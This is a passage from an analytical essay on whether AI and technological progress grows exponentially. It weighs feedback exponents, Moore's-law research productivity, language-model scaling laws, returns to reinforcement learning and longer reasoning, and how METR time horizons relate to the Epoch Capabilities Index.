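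Logarithmic returns are more surprising. With V = ln W, the equation is dW/dt = cN ln W, starting from some W above one. The integral of dW/ln W is close to W/ln W when W is large, so W is roughly R ln R. Under exponential resources, R is roughly (cN₀/g)e^(gt) and ln R roughly gt, which gives

W ≈ cN₀ · t · e^(gt).

The growth rate of knowledge tends to g, as it does for any exponential multiplied by a power of time. If resources double yearly, knowledge still grows about 2.2-fold in the tenth year. But computing speed grows only linearly, because V is the logarithm of an exponential. Linear growth is hard to reconcile with a century of exponential gains in speed per dollar.

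Knowledge itself grows linearly only if returns diminish much more sharply. Sandberg cites Rescher's law, by which the number of first-rate scientific findings is proportional to the logarithm of cumulative investment. In Kurzweil's framework this corresponds to V = e^(−W), which is Moravec's starting assumption with the sign of the exponent reversed. Each new finding then slows research by the same factor.

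Sandberg also sees no reason why resources (N) should grow on a fixed schedule if knowledge (W) makes the economy richer, and he says any positive feedback from W to N would produce a finite-time singularity. This is true for Kurzweil's φ = 1, where even slight feedback raises the exponent above 1, but not always when returns diminish. If N is proportional to W^ε, the equation becomes dW/dt = cW^(φ+ε), which gives a singularity only if φ + ε exceeds 1. With φ = 0.5, ε must be above 0.5. The same condition determines whether AI that supplies its own research input would produce a singularity.

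### Moore's law as a test

Many economic growth models assume that the growth rate of productivity is proportional to the number of researchers. This is Kurzweil's equation with growing resources, dW/dt = cNW, where W is productivity and N is the number of researchers. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) tests this assumption, and its best-known case is Moore's law.

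"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures output by the number of transistors on a chip, which has doubled about every two years since 1971, a steady growth rate of 35 per cent a year. For input, it adds up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers and divides the total by the average earnings of highly educated workers to estimate how many researchers the money could have hired. That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014.

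If φ had been one, the growth rate of chip density would have risen 18-fold, as research effort did, and by 2014 density would have been doubling about every 40 days. Instead it kept doubling every two years, so each unit of research effort produced a smaller and smaller percentage gain.

Bloom and colleagues model such cases by setting the growth rate of technology A to αA^(−β)S, where S is research effort and α here is a constant. Multiplying by A gives the general equation above with φ = 1 − β. For growth to be steady, A must grow at the growth rate of S divided by β, which is the same as the formula g/(1 − φ). Research effort grew by about 7 per cent a year and chip density by 35 per cent, so β is 0.2 and φ is 0.8.

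With φ = 0.8, constant resources give growth as t^5. The equation implies that chip density would have risen about a thousandfold by 2014 if firms had held research effort at its 1971 level. It actually rose about three-million-fold. Exponential growth in computing therefore depended on exponential growth in research, consistent with the middle row of the table for φ below one.

This is good evidence against φ = 1, but it does not confirm the value 0.8 or the power law itself. Bloom and colleagues calculate β from the same two growth rates it is meant to reconcile, so it fits them automatically. A proper test would need a long period in which research effort grew at a clearly different rate. The 18-fold rise in research effort is also uncertain. It becomes anywhere from 8-fold to 26-fold when research spending is counted more narrowly or more broadly, and 347-fold when only Intel is counted.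 Researchers may also duplicate each other's work, so that doubling their number less than doubles the flow of ideas. If output depends on S^0.75, a variant that Bloom and colleagues consider, φ is about 0.85.

The blogger behind Nintil wondered whether ideas had become harder to find or Intel, which weighs heavily in the data, had become worse at finding them. He redid the calculation with only the chip manufacturer TSMC and the equipment suppliers. Effective research still rose about eightfold between 1995 and 2015. That is faster yearly growth than in the original baseline, and with chip density still growing at 35 per cent a year, it would put φ near 0.7. The result therefore holds without Intel, but he doubts the usual interpretation. Later projects are harder, but researchers also have better tools, and it is unclear why the difficulty should grow faster than the tools improve. The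 exponent φ is the net effect of the two. A value of 0.7 or 0.8 means that better tools raise the absolute pace of progress, but not enough to keep the percentage growth rate constant without more research.

Chips are an unusually favourable case. For the American economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has stayed flat or fallen. Bloom and colleagues estimate β at 3.4 for the whole economy, which makes φ about −2.4. For most of the crop yields they studied, they estimate β between 2.5 and 7.2, although one of their two measures for cotton shows research becoming more productive over time.

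Kurzweil's own data also point to diminishing returns. At φ = 1, the growth rate of computing speed is proportional to resources, N. In his fitted curve that growth rate doubles every 57 years, so resources would have grown by only 1.2 per cent a year. The 2005 appendix puts spending on computation at about a trillion dollars a year. At 1.2 per cent growth, spending would have been some 280 billion dollars in 1900, when computing meant mechanical calculators and the tabulating machines of the US census. Resources must have grown far faster than 1.2 per cent a year, so with φ = 1 computing speed would have accelerated far more sharply than he found.

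The acceleration also has not continued as the fit predicts. The doubling time of Kurzweil's curve falls from 1.9 years in 1963 to 0.9 years in 2023, but Genewein and colleagues report a 1.5-fold yearly gain in price-performance over the past six decades, which means a doubling time of about 1.7 years. The two series do not measure exactly the same thing, but a feedback exponent below one produces this pattern of steady growth alongside rising investment.

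### The complexity brake

In October 2011 Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves made a similar point without equations in the best-known attack on Kurzweil's forecast. They argued in *Technology Review* that the singularity would not arrive by 2045. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they reasoned that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that developers could get the software by understanding the brain in scientific detail, duplicating brains or building an equivalent from scratch. Understanding the brain well enough by 2045, they argued, would require a massive acceleration of science.

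Allen and Greaves expected the opposite, because of what they called the complexity brake. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they wrote that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more", because closer study reveals more variation between neurons.

In the model, the brake is a feedback exponent φ below one, or below zero on a strict reading. It rules out Kurzweil's double exponential but allows exponential growth. It can still determine whether a forecast for a particular year comes true. If research effort on the brain grows by 5 per cent a year, knowledge would grow about 30-fold over the 34 years from 2011 to 2045 with φ = 0.5, but only 2.3-fold with φ = −1. Allen and Greaves could therefore be right about the date even if progress is exponential throughout.

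In *Kurzweil Responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen cited only the 2001 essay, ignored the arguments in *The Singularity Is Near* and had apparently not read the book. The complaint about sources may be fair, but the book's appendix still assumes V = c₁W, which rules out the brake. The 2001 essay has a better answer. Critics of the human genome project calculated that it would take thousands of years at the scanning speeds of the time, but it finished slightly ahead of its fifteen-year schedule. Kurzweil expected brain scanning to improve in the same way.

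The main question is whether understanding improves along with measurement. Faster machines can sequence a genome, but Allen and Greaves were talking about what researchers make of the data once they have it. Their argument has weakened for a different reason, which is that developers of language models built their systems from scratch and got a long way without a detailed theory of the brain. That removes one reason to think the complexity brake applies to AI, though AI research may well have a brake of its own.

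A single variable W may also make progress look smoother than it is. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the philosopher David Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis says that AI progress faces bottlenecks as well as diminishing returns, because it needs better search, computation and storage, among other things, and the component hardest to improve can hold back the rest. If one component stopped improving, φ would fall as the others advanced, so no single exponent would describe the whole history.

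### What W measures

All of this assumes that knowledge can be measured, but W has no unit, unlike speed per dollar. Bloom and colleagues call even the question of what units ideas have "troublesome". By convention, they define one idea as raising productivity by a fixed percentage, so a constant flow of ideas means exponential growth.

Measuring knowledge by W^a instead of W changes the feedback exponent from φ to 1 − (1 − φ)/a. With φ = 0.5, using W² raises the exponent to 0.75, and using the square root of W lowers it to zero. For any positive a, the new exponent stays on the same side of one, so this kind of change preserves the boundary between diminishing returns and a singularity. Switching to ln W does not preserve it, because exponential growth becomes linear and Kurzweil's double exponential becomes a plain exponential.

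Some disagreements about the pace of science may come down to how progress is measured. *The Singularity is not coming* argues that scientific progress is linear even though the number of scientists and engineers has grown exponentially. It dismisses patent counts and similar evidence for exponential progress as measures of how many people work in a field. Bloom and colleagues find exponential improvement in chips alongside a large rise in research effort. In their units, that improvement is a steady flow of ideas, so the total number of ideas has grown linearly. The two accounts can therefore fit the same chip data and still describe its growth differently, and the same difficulty arises with any measure of AI capability.

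## Whether returns to compute follow a power law or a logarithm

If compute grows exponentially, output grows exponentially under a power law but only linearly under a logarithm. Researchers have found both relationships, in different outputs. Language models' error in predicting text closely follows a power law. Test scores tend to follow a logarithm, rising by a similar number of points for each doubling of compute until they approach a ceiling. In older uses of computing, such as chess programs and weather forecasts, either curve fits.

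### Prediction error

In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the early scaling law used in the examples above. It describes pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. Loss falls as compute to the power −0.050, or −1/20. Forethought points out that on Kaplan's chart, loss falls from 6 to 3 while compute rises a millionfold. The exponents for the number of parameters (about −1/13) and the amount of data (about −1/11) were slightly larger in magnitude.

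A logarithm approximates this power law only over a limited range of compute. If a millionfold increase in compute cut loss from 6 to 3, a second millionfold increase would cut it to 1.5 under the power law and to zero under the logarithm. The curves also differ within the measured range. After the first thousandfold increase, loss is 4.24 under the power law and 4.5 under the logarithm, and loss measurements are precise enough to detect that difference.

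In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula with a floor, usually called the Chinchilla law after the model they trained. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives it as

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, the word fragments in the training text. If a developer divides compute between the two in the best way, the reducible loss falls as compute to the power −0.154. Halving it then takes about 90 times as much compute.

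The 90-fold and million-fold figures describe much the same behaviour, despite the large difference between them. Under the Chinchilla law, a run of 5.4 × 10^19 FLOP gives a loss of 2.69, and 90 times as much compute lowers it to 2.19. A power law without a floor, drawn through those two points, has an exponent of 0.046, close to Kaplan's. Over the next 90-fold increase, the exponent drops to 0.027 because the floor makes up more of the remaining loss.

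*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys the published exponents and finds the same pattern across more studies. Nearly all studies get an exponent of about 0.05 when they leave out the floor. In one dataset, adding a floor raises the exponent from 0.067 to 0.120 and the share of variation the curve explains from 96 to 99.99 per cent.

Fits with a floor still give different exponents. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports exponents of 0.092 to 0.106 from Porian and colleagues (2024) and 0.093 from its own experiments. The last column of the table assumes that compute grows fourfold a year.

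| Fit | Floor | Exponent | Compute needed to halve the loss above the floor | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | none | 0.050 | 1.05 million times | 10 |
| Chinchilla, 2022 | 1.69 | 0.154 | 90 times | 3.2 |
| Porian and colleagues, 2024 | 1.68 to 2.01 | 0.092 to 0.106 | 690 to 1,900 times | 4.7 to 5.4 |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025 | 1.9 | 0.093 | 1,700 times | 5.4 |

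Differences in training text and tokenization may account for part of the spread. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, treats a scaling law as a local empirical model whose slope can change from one setting to another.

The floor can be very hard to measure. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla form to models trained on particle jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce. Any floor between 0 and about 0.2 fitted almost equally well, because a change in the exponent for data could offset a change in the floor.

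The best evidence for the power law with a floor is OpenAI's accurate prediction of GPT-4's final loss on a body of code. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* recounts that OpenAI made the prediction by fitting such a law to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. That is a long extrapolation, although it concerns loss and not what the model could do.

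### Test scores after reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers improve a model's reasoning with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for correct answers. They often measure progress by the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed, which cannot exceed one. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that an S-shaped curve fits the pass rate more stably than a power law does:

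R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

Here R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets the steepness.

This formula behaves like a power law at both ends and like a logarithm in the middle. When compute is far below C_mid, the gain grows roughly as C^B. Around C_mid, it grows almost linearly with ln C. Far above C_mid, the remaining gap to the ceiling shrinks as C^(−B), as reducible loss does in pretraining.

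The middle of the curve, from 20 to 80 per cent of the total gain, is nearly straight when plotted against the logarithm of compute, deviating from a line by at most 2 per cent of the total gain. With B = 1, this stretch covers a 16-fold increase in compute.

The longest run by Khatri and colleagues used 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI chip). A curve fitted to the first half of the run predicted the second half well. But their fits generally exclude the first 1,500 hours, so even this run covers only a 67-fold range of compute. The ceiling depended on the method. Higher numerical precision in the model's final layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, while many other changes mainly affected how quickly the model approached it.

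Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the S-curve with a logarithm. They trained a model with 14 billion parameters and fitted both curves to its scores over the first 200 training steps. Both curves explained more than 99 per cent of the variation on average, and they were often nearly indistinguishable. They then continued training to step 350, which almost doubled the compute. A run trained on mathematics alone stayed closer to the logarithm, while a run trained on mathematics and code flattened out, as the S-curve predicts.

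Cheng and colleagues also derive both curves from one simplified model, in which training shifts probability towards reasoning strategies that work. Each curve approximates the model's result over a limited range of compute, so a good logarithmic fit is weak evidence that gains will continue at the same pace.

Compute for reinforcement learning could for a time grow faster than total compute, because it started as a small share of the total. According to Khatri and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model, used 3.75 per cent as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. A developer starting from that ratio could increase reinforcement learning compute 27-fold before it equalled pretraining compute. If each doubling brought the same gain, gains would come quickly during that period and more slowly afterwards.

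### Five fields with longer records

In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) collected data on performance and computing power in five fields. They fitted performance to the logarithm of computing power and, separately, to power laws.

| Field | Measure of performance | Gain from ten times the computing power | R², logarithm | Power-law exponent | R², power law |
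|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 242 points | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Go | Elo rating | 246 points | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.63 |
| Weather | error in temperature forecasts 3 to 7 days ahead | 0.30 to 0.36 °F less error | 0.73 to 0.94 | −0.02 to −0.04 | 0.73 to 0.92 |
| Protein folding | match with the real structure, from 0 to 100 | 6.7 points | 0.87 | 0.04 | 0.88 |
| Oil exploration | BP's success rate in offshore exploratory wells, trend removed | 43 percentage points | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.78 |

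Thompson and colleagues conclude that computing power explains 49 to 94 per cent of the improvement in the areas they studied, and that linear gains required exponential increases in computing power. Chess programs used 38 per cent more computing power each year, which is a tenfold increase about every seven years. At 242 Elo points per tenfold increase, this should add 34 points a year, and the actual average was 37.6. The same calculation for three-day weather forecasts predicts that the error should fall by 0.06 °F a year. It fell from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017, which is also 0.06 °F a year.

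Thompson and colleagues rely mainly on engineers' own experiments to argue that computing power caused the gains. The US weather agency, for example, tests whether longer calculations improve its forecasts before it buys faster machines. Such tests are good evidence that computing power has some effect, but the percentages probably overstate its size. Algorithms improved over the same decades, and a fit to computing power alone will include part of their contribution. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge this when they credit computing power "and implicitly the algorithm changes needed to harness it".

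The evidence is thin for protein folding and oil. About 200 papers on protein folding yielded only five usable figures for computing power. The oil analysis was meant to cover four companies but includes only BP, because two had too few data points and the third's records looked implausible. BP's computing power rose about 200,000-fold. At the fitted rate of 43 percentage points per tenfold increase, that would add 228 points to a success rate that cannot exceed 100%. The fit works only on the assumption that drilling became harder, lowering the success rate by 14 points every year.

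The power laws fit about as well as the logarithms, though the R² values are not strictly comparable because one set of fits predicts performance and the other its logarithm. For chess, the two curves are

1,078 + 242 log₁₀ C and 1,175 × C^0.05,

where C is the number of positions a program examines per second. Between one position and 100 million, they never differ by more than about 200 Elo points, and the typical program misses the logarithmic line by 180. At a trillion positions a second, the logarithm gives a rating of about 3,980 and the power law 4,680.

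A power law with a small exponent is easier to tell apart from a logarithm when the data cover a wider range of compute. If output follows a power law with a small exponent α while compute grows by a factor of R, a logarithm through the first and last points differs from it by at most about (α ln R)/8 of the total gain. With α = 0.05, that is 3 per cent for a hundredfold increase in compute and 9 per cent for a millionfold increase. Loss can be measured precisely enough to detect a gap of this size, but Elo ratings and test scores usually cannot.

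Thompson and colleagues use both descriptions. In their theoretical section, they assume a power law and note that exponential growth in computing power can more than make up for diminishing returns. In the abstract, they instead present the need for exponential increases as a departure from the power laws of economic theory. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2023), a later version, calls the same finding consistent with economic theory.

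For chess and Go, the law also depends on whether playing strength is measured in Elo points or in odds of winning, because the Elo scale is logarithmic. Every 400 points multiply a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten. The gain of 242 points from a tenfold increase in computing power therefore multiplies the odds by four, so the odds follow a power law in computing power with an exponent of 0.6.

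### The scaling paradox

The philosopher Toby Ord drew a pessimistic conclusion from results like these in the Forethought essay *The Scaling Paradox*. He starts with charts that OpenAI published in 2024 for o1, its first reasoning model. On a logarithmic compute axis, accuracy on competition mathematics rises in a straight line, both with the compute used in training and with the compute used to answer, so the returns are logarithmic. In computer science, needing exponentially more computation for linear gains usually means that a problem is intractable, or at least that the method is close to brute force.

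Ord finds the same pattern across generations of models. GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. Each step brought what he calls a perceptible improvement. He argues that in any other field, people would expect to notice a difference after a 70-fold increase in resources.

Ord then turns to Kaplan's scaling law, under which the compute required rises as the 20th power of accuracy. This is better than exponential growth, since computer scientists generally count polynomial requirements as tractable, but Ord replies that the powers they have in mind are rarely higher than three. He also argues that the Chinchilla results are worse, because their curve bends on logarithmic axes and the compute required therefore rises faster than a power law predicts. This is true of total loss, but the loss above the floor follows an exact power law in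 the Chinchilla formula.

His last premise is that better algorithms lower only the constant in the cost curve and leave its shape alone.

Ord concludes from these premises that the scaling laws are evidence of "poor but predictable scaling". But if compute grows fivefold a year, a 70-fold increase takes about 2.6 years, so the perceptible improvements can come fairly often as long as developers can pay for them. In 2020 developers could still increase their spending by a factor of thousands.

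Ord adds that the value of AI might rise much faster than its measured quality. If accuracy grows as C^0.05 and revenue as accuracy to the power m, revenue grows as C^(0.05m), which outpaces compute when m is above 20. That is a demanding condition, but m can be lower if hardware keeps getting cheaper, because developers need revenue to keep up only with their spending, which then grows more slowly than compute.

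I think the comparison with intractable problems is the weakest part of the argument. A problem is called intractable because the compute needed to solve it explodes as the problem grows without limit, but developers only need to reach some useful level of capability. They can infer from poor scaling that each step will take far more compute than the last, but not how many steps they need.

### Algorithms that change the exponent

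*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* challenges Ord's premise about algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs, the standard neural networks for language before 2017, and transformers, the design behind today's language models, at a range of sizes. With a loss floor of 1.9, reducible loss scaled as compute to the power −0.067 for the LSTMs and −0.093 for the transformers.

Because the transformer's exponent is larger, its advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. To match a transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39. The ratio of LSTM compute to transformer compute therefore grows as C^0.39, or by a factor of 2.4 for every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute. In the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach one level of reducible loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. If compute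 grows fourfold a year, reducible loss halves every 5.4 years with the transformer's exponent, compared with 7.5 years with the LSTM's.

Changes since the first transformers have had much less effect on the exponent. When Gundlach and colleagues replaced four modern components with older versions, the exponent fell only from 0.093 to 0.089. Ord's premise is therefore roughly right for the components they tested, but the arrival of the transformer contradicts it.

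The gain from better balancing model size and data also grows with scale. Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most additional compute on larger models, with data growing only as C^0.27. In the Chinchilla formula, the part of the loss that depends on data would then fall as C^(−0.27 × 0.28), or about C^(−0.076). This term dominates at large scale, so reducible loss falls with half the exponent it would have under the best allocation. At 2023 budgets, the better balance was worth a factor of 3.7.

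Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate these results to 2023 compute levels and get a 3,360-fold total efficiency gain since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, 88 per cent of that gain comes from the transformer and the better balance. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) had estimated the transformer's contribution at only about sevenfold, or 20 per cent of the total.

The larger estimate extrapolates very far from experiments on models with at most 29 million parameters. Making the gap between the two exponents 25 per cent smaller or larger would change the total gain to 485-fold or about 36,000-fold, even with the curves fixed to match the measurements at 10^16 FLOP. The evidence that a gap exists is stronger than the evidence for its size, although more careful tuning of the LSTM might narrow the gap.

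Scale-dependent gains also make the rate of algorithmic progress depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large transformers that use a more efficient variant of the design. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows about 63 per cent a year, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two.

### Returns to longer reasoning

Developers can also use more compute when a model answers a question, by letting it reason longer or try many times. The returns to this extra compute are hard to isolate because reasoning models have usually had extra training as well. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes o1's gains to a new training method rather than a large increase in training compute. According to Ord, Epoch AI credited about half of the benefit to training and half to longer reasoning.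 He points out that this split is uncertain, because the trained model wrote about twice as much reasoning as the original even with its hidden reasoning switched off.

In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), Ord compares o1 with earlier work by another team, which ran language models up to thousands of times on each problem and kept the best answer. Between about 20 and 80 per cent, that team's success rates rose in nearly a straight line against the logarithm of compute, as o1's did. OpenAI left the numbers off o1's compute axis, so outsiders could not tell how much better o1 was than simple repetition.

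The results for o3, o1's successor, had a similar problem. OpenAI reported that o3 scored 76 and 88 per cent on the ARC-AGI puzzles, while o1 had scored at most 32 per cent. But the more expensive version of o3 cost about $3,000 a task and used over a thousand times as much compute as the cheapest version of o1. OpenAI had also tuned o3 for the puzzles. Since the two models never ran at the same cost, we can't tell from the chart how much the returns improved. Ord suggests looking for a steeper line or a higher ceiling, because a shift to the left means only that the same results cost less by a constant factor.

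Oliver Sourbut's forum post *better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* asks whether there is a general reason for such returns. His simplest model generates k proposals and picks the best. Let X be the quality of one proposal, and let M(s) be the average of e^(sX) for some positive s. The average of e^(s·max) cannot exceed k·M(s), because the largest of k positive terms is smaller than their sum. It follows that

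E[max] ≤ (ln k + ln M(s))/s,

so expected quality grows at most logarithmically with the number of proposals. If quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, choosing the best value of s gives an even tighter limit of σ√(2 ln k). Going from 100 proposals to 10,000 raises this limit only from 3.0σ to 4.3σ. With exponentially growing compute, quality would then rise no faster than the square root of time.

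The proof fails when M(s) is infinite, which happens if exceptional proposals are common enough. Suppose the chance that a proposal exceeds x falls as x^(−a), with a above one. The best of k proposals then grows as k^(1/a), which is a power law, so exponentially growing compute gives exponential improvement. Sourbut adds that the system must also be able to recognise the exceptional proposals. That may be realistic where answers are easy to check, as with a formal proof, but much less so for a business plan.

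Search through a tree of possible moves can also give logarithmic returns. With b options at each step, looking d steps ahead takes about b^d evaluations, so with compute C the search reaches a depth of about ln(C)/ln(b). If every extra step adds the same amount of quality, quality also grows logarithmically with compute. Better heuristics help by ruling out options. Forethought notes that alpha-beta pruning, a standard technique in chess programs, halves the exponent in the number of evaluations. The same compute can then search up to twice as deep. Quality rises more for each doubling of compute, but returns remain logarithmic.

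Forecasting a chaotic system has a similar structure, because errors in the starting data grow exponentially, so each extra day of forecast requires multiplying the data's precision by a constant factor. The search for useful combinations of ideas has this structure too, because the number of possibilities grows exponentially with the number of parts. In both cases, Sourbut's conclusion depends on each extra day or part having about the same value. If later days or parts were worth progressively more, returns could be better than logarithmic.

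In a follow-up comment, Sourbut lists cases that seem to need exponential inputs for each increment of progress, including o1-style reasoning, deep-learning scaling laws and Wright's law. He cautions that whether the gains look uniform depends on how one measures output. For example, Wright's law is a power law in cost, and its returns become logarithmic only if one measures the logarithm of cost.

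## How the choice of capability measure sets the shape of growth

Sourbut's caution about Wright's law also applies to AI capability. The same series of models can correctly be described as improving linearly or exponentially, depending on how capability is measured.

### What different scales allow

Scales differ in how far one can relabel them without losing information. An ordinal scale records only order, like finishing places in a race, so any relabelling that keeps the order works equally well. An interval scale also records the relative size of differences, so one can change only its zero and its unit, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. A ratio scale, such as length, money or elapsed time, also has a natural zero, so only its unit is arbitrary.

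On an ordinal scale, which only ranks models, the question of whether capability grows exponentially or polynomially has no answer. Suppose a developer releases one model a year, and each beats the last in every comparison. If that is all we know, we can score the models 1, 2, 3, 4 or 1, 4, 9, 16 or 1, 2, 4, 8, because all three sequences rank them the same way. Growth is linear under the first, quadratic under the second and exponential under the third.

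An interval scale is enough to identify linear growth, because equal yearly gains stay equal whatever the zero and unit. It is also enough to identify gains that double every year. But identifying a level that grows by a constant factor, such as doubling, requires a ratio scale, because moving the zero changes the ratios between levels. For example, adding 100 to the series 1, 2, 4, 8 gives 101, 102, 104, 108, in which the gains still double but the level rises by only 1 to 4 per cent a year.

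Even ratio scales leave some choice of measure. The side of a square and its area are both legitimate measures of its size, but if the side doubles every year, the area quadruples. As with Kurzweil's W, exponential growth stays exponential if we switch to a power of the measure, but not if we switch to its logarithm. The two best-known measures of AI progress also differ by a logarithm.

### Time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index

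METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of task a model can complete. Its tasks come from three suites, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. SWAA contains small software operations, HCAST harder software engineering problems, and RE-Bench research engineering in machine learning. METR estimates how long skilled people need for each task, runs each model around eight times, and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time t:

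P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β).

Here h is the 50% time horizon, the value of t at which the model has a one-half chance of success. The slope β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. With β = 1, a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon and 20 per cent of the time on tasks four times as long. Task length is always the time a human takes, however long the model takes.

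The same curve can give the horizon for any other success rate. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, but both doubled about every 205 days.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses benchmark scores and no human timings. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* sets out the method, which gives each model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α:

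score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent on it. The values in the original fit were chosen to best reproduce 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks. No single benchmark covers the whole range, but models tested on several benchmarks link the easy ones to the hard ones. Epoch AI now uses 41 benchmarks.

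The predictions stay the same if one adds a constant to every C and D, or multiplies them all by a constant and divides the slopes by it, so the zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* sets them using WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, and on that scale GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The published index puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. GPT-5 is 66 per cent above GPT-4 on the first scale and 19 per cent above it on the second, but neither percentage is meaningful because both depend on where the zero is. The ratio of one gap between models to another is the same on both scales. Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so that a ten-point gain should "in theory" be equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

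This linearity depends on writing the model in terms of C. Let K_m = e^(C_m) and K_b = e^(D_b). The same equation then becomes

score/(1 − score) = (K_m/K_b)^α.

The left side is the odds of a correct answer. The versions using C and K predict identical scores, so benchmark results can't be used to choose between them. But if C rises by the same amount every year, K grows exponentially. The ECI could have been an exponential index without changing the data or the fit.

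METR's curve has the same form when written with logarithms, as σ(β(ln h − ln t)), where ln h corresponds to capability and ln t to difficulty. The main difference is that METR bases a task's difficulty on how long humans take to do it, while Epoch AI infers difficulty from the scores. Working time has a natural zero, which gives METR a reason to report h instead of ln h.

### The same models on both scales

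GPT-4, released in March 2023, has an ECI score of 125.8 from Epoch AI and a 50% horizon of 3.5 minutes in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026. GPT-5, released in August 2025, has a score of 150 and a horizon of 214 minutes. The ECI score therefore rose by 24.2 points while the horizon grew 61-fold, or 5.9 doublings, which is about 4.1 points per doubling. METR's correction of March 2026 lowered recent horizons by up to 20 per cent. If GPT-5's fell by that much, the ECI score would have risen by 4.3 points per doubling. When the ECI was new, Epoch AI estimated roughly 5 points per doubling.

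If each doubling of the horizon takes the same number of ECI points, one can divide the gap between the two models into equal steps and calculate the horizon at each.

| Position | ECI | 50% horizon, minutes | Minutes gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 125.8 | 3.5 | |
| One third of the way | 133.9 | 13.8 | 10.3 |
| Two thirds of the way | 141.9 | 54.3 | 40.5 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 214 | 159.7 |

The steps are equal on the index, but the last accounts for three quarters of the gain in minutes. 

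Two models cannot establish this relationship, because a straight line and an exponential can both pass through any two points. The evidence comes from fits to more models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* fitted the logarithm of METR's horizon to the raw capability score and got

h = exp(3.69C − 4.58),

with an R² of 0.85. With h in minutes, the formula gives 3.8 for GPT-4 and 181 for GPT-5, fairly close to METR's values. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* reports an R² above 0.99 for a version of the index that Anthropic calculates with its own additional benchmarks. Newer models tend to do better on both measures, so some correlation would appear even if the link between them were loose. Still, a straight line on one scale and an exponential on the other are clearly compatible.

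The forum post *How to game the METR plot* reports that accuracy on the HCAST tasks, calculated without human times, is enough to reproduce the straight-line trend in the logarithm of the horizon. The spread of task lengths would explain this. If a suite has about as many tasks between one and two hours as between two and four, each doubling of the horizon adds about the same number of solved tasks. The share of tasks solved then rises linearly with the logarithm of the horizon until all of them are solved. The post also warns that only 14 tasks fell in the range that mattered most for leading models in late 2025, so one or two extra successes could lengthen a horizon considerably.

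### From errors per step to length of task

A simple model of failure connects small gains in accuracy with large gains in task length. Suppose an agent makes an error at each step with probability ε, independently of what came before, and a single error ruins the task. It completes n steps with probability (1 − ε)^n. This equals one half when

n = ln 2/(−ln(1 − ε)) ≈ 0.69/ε.

An agent with a 1 per cent error rate per step has a 50 per cent chance of completing a 69-step task. Halving the error rate to 0.5 per cent doubles that length to 138 steps. If the error rate falls as a power of compute, ε = KC^(−α), the task length an agent can complete with even odds is approximately (0.69/K)C^α. Exponential growth in compute therefore gives exponential growth in task length.

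The table shows one path of progress, in which the error rate halves every year.

| Year | Error per step | Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | log₂ of steps | Success on a 100-step task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 92% | 8 | 3.1 | 0.02% |
| 1 | 4% | 96% | 17 | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| 2 | 2% | 98% | 34 | 5.1 | 13% |
| 3 | 1% | 99% | 69 | 6.1 | 37% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 99.5% | 138 | 7.1 | 61% |
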